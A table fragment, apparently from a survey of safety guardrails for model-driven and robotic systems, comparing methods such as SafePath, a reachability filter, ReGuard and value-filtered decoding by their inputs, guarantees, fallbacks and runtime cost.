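| SafePath | letter probabilities, calibration cases and predicted traffic | the set contains a safe path with probability 1 − α if cases are exchangeable and the model proposes a safe path | hand over to a person | 2 | two model calls in sequence |
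| Reachability filter | recorded motions, current state and obstacle positions | no collisions if noise is bounded, the data suffice, obstacles are visible and still, and the robot can stop | correct the plan or use the previous safe one | 1 | 0.04 to 0.22 s per check |
| ReGuard | a training simulator and a description of the scene | none | substitute a recovery action | 1, plus the guardrail model | one pass of a small model per step |
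| Simulation before deployment | a model of the machine and its measured performance | none for the real machine; the checks hold only in the simulator | keep the current settings and ask for a revision | 1 per proposal, plus any calls for diagnosis | at least one simulated run per proposal |
| Value-filtered decoding | the model's internal activations and examples of safe replies | limits needless interventions, not unsafe outputs, if new safe replies resemble the examples | draw another token, then use the highest-scoring one | 1 reply, with up to K candidates per token | a small network's calculation per candidate token |
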